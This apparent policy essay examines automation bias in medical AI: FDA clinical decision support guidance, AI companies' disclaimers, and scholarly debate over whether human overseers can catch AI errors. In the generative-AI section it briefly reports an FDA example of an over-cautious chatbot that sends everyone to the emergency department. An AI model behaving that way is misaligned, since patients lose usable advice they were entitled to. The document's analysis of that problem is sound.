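Under a 2016 US law, software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The guidance lists two errors that automation bias can cause: following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The second is over-reliance on the software's silence, though it may look like under-reliance. The passage doesn't mention professionals who reject correct advice.

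Other parts of the guidance could reduce both errors. The FDA recommends that developers describe how they tested the software, identify groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely, and point out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. A doctor could use this information to decide which recommendations to doubt. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the advice.

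The new guidance is more permissive about single recommendations. The 2022 version required software to offer more than one. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees a single recommendation has nothing to compare it with, which might increase over-reliance. But adding inferior options would give the doctor more ways to choose wrongly.

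Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The concern is sound, since many later experiments have found people following wrong advice. The FDA could have strengthened its case by citing newer research, but that research also includes evidence of under-reliance.

In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper ranks these devices partly by how independently they act and partly by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The ranking does not include the consequences of ignoring a correct output. The paper does address devices that are too cautious. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a chatbot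 that sent everyone to the emergency department would count as harmful, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make its advice any less directive. The paper changes no policy, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### What AI companies tell users

AI companies' notices deal almost entirely with over-reliance. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. A line under the chat box has also told them that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Neither notice explains which answers are more likely to be wrong or how ChatGPT compares with the user's alternatives.

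AI models now rarely include warnings in their answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. Constant disclaimers protect people only a little, so the loss may matter less than it appears to. It would matter more if the earlier disclaimers had appeared mainly on doubtful answers, but these figures don't show whether they did.

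### The dispute over human oversight

Laws that rely on human overseers assume that people can catch an AI's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person who makes the final decision. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

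Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, shares the worry that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, but would redesign oversight so that it doesn't depend on trusting any one overseer. Laux's proposals include collective decisions, limited terms for overseers and review by courts. In a later paper on automation bias in the AI Act, Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the Act places the duty of awareness on suppliers, although the way an organization uses a system also causes over-reliance. For example, a supplier can't control how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist.

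Defenders of oversight can reply that overseers do catch mistakes in some settings. In the British screening study, arbitrators overruled most of the AI's false alarms. Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a detection task, so designers can measure how well people do it and try to improve it.

But for about every 25 healthy women they spared a needless recall, they also overruled the AI on one woman with cancer. If a recall would have found every one of these cancers, overruling the AI was worthwhile only if missing a cancer was less than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. The true threshold is higher, because in many of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place and a recall might not have found the cancer. Under Green's proposal, an agency would need this kind of evidence before relying on human oversight, and the evidence would have to cover the correct advice that overseers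 reject as well as the mistakes they catch.
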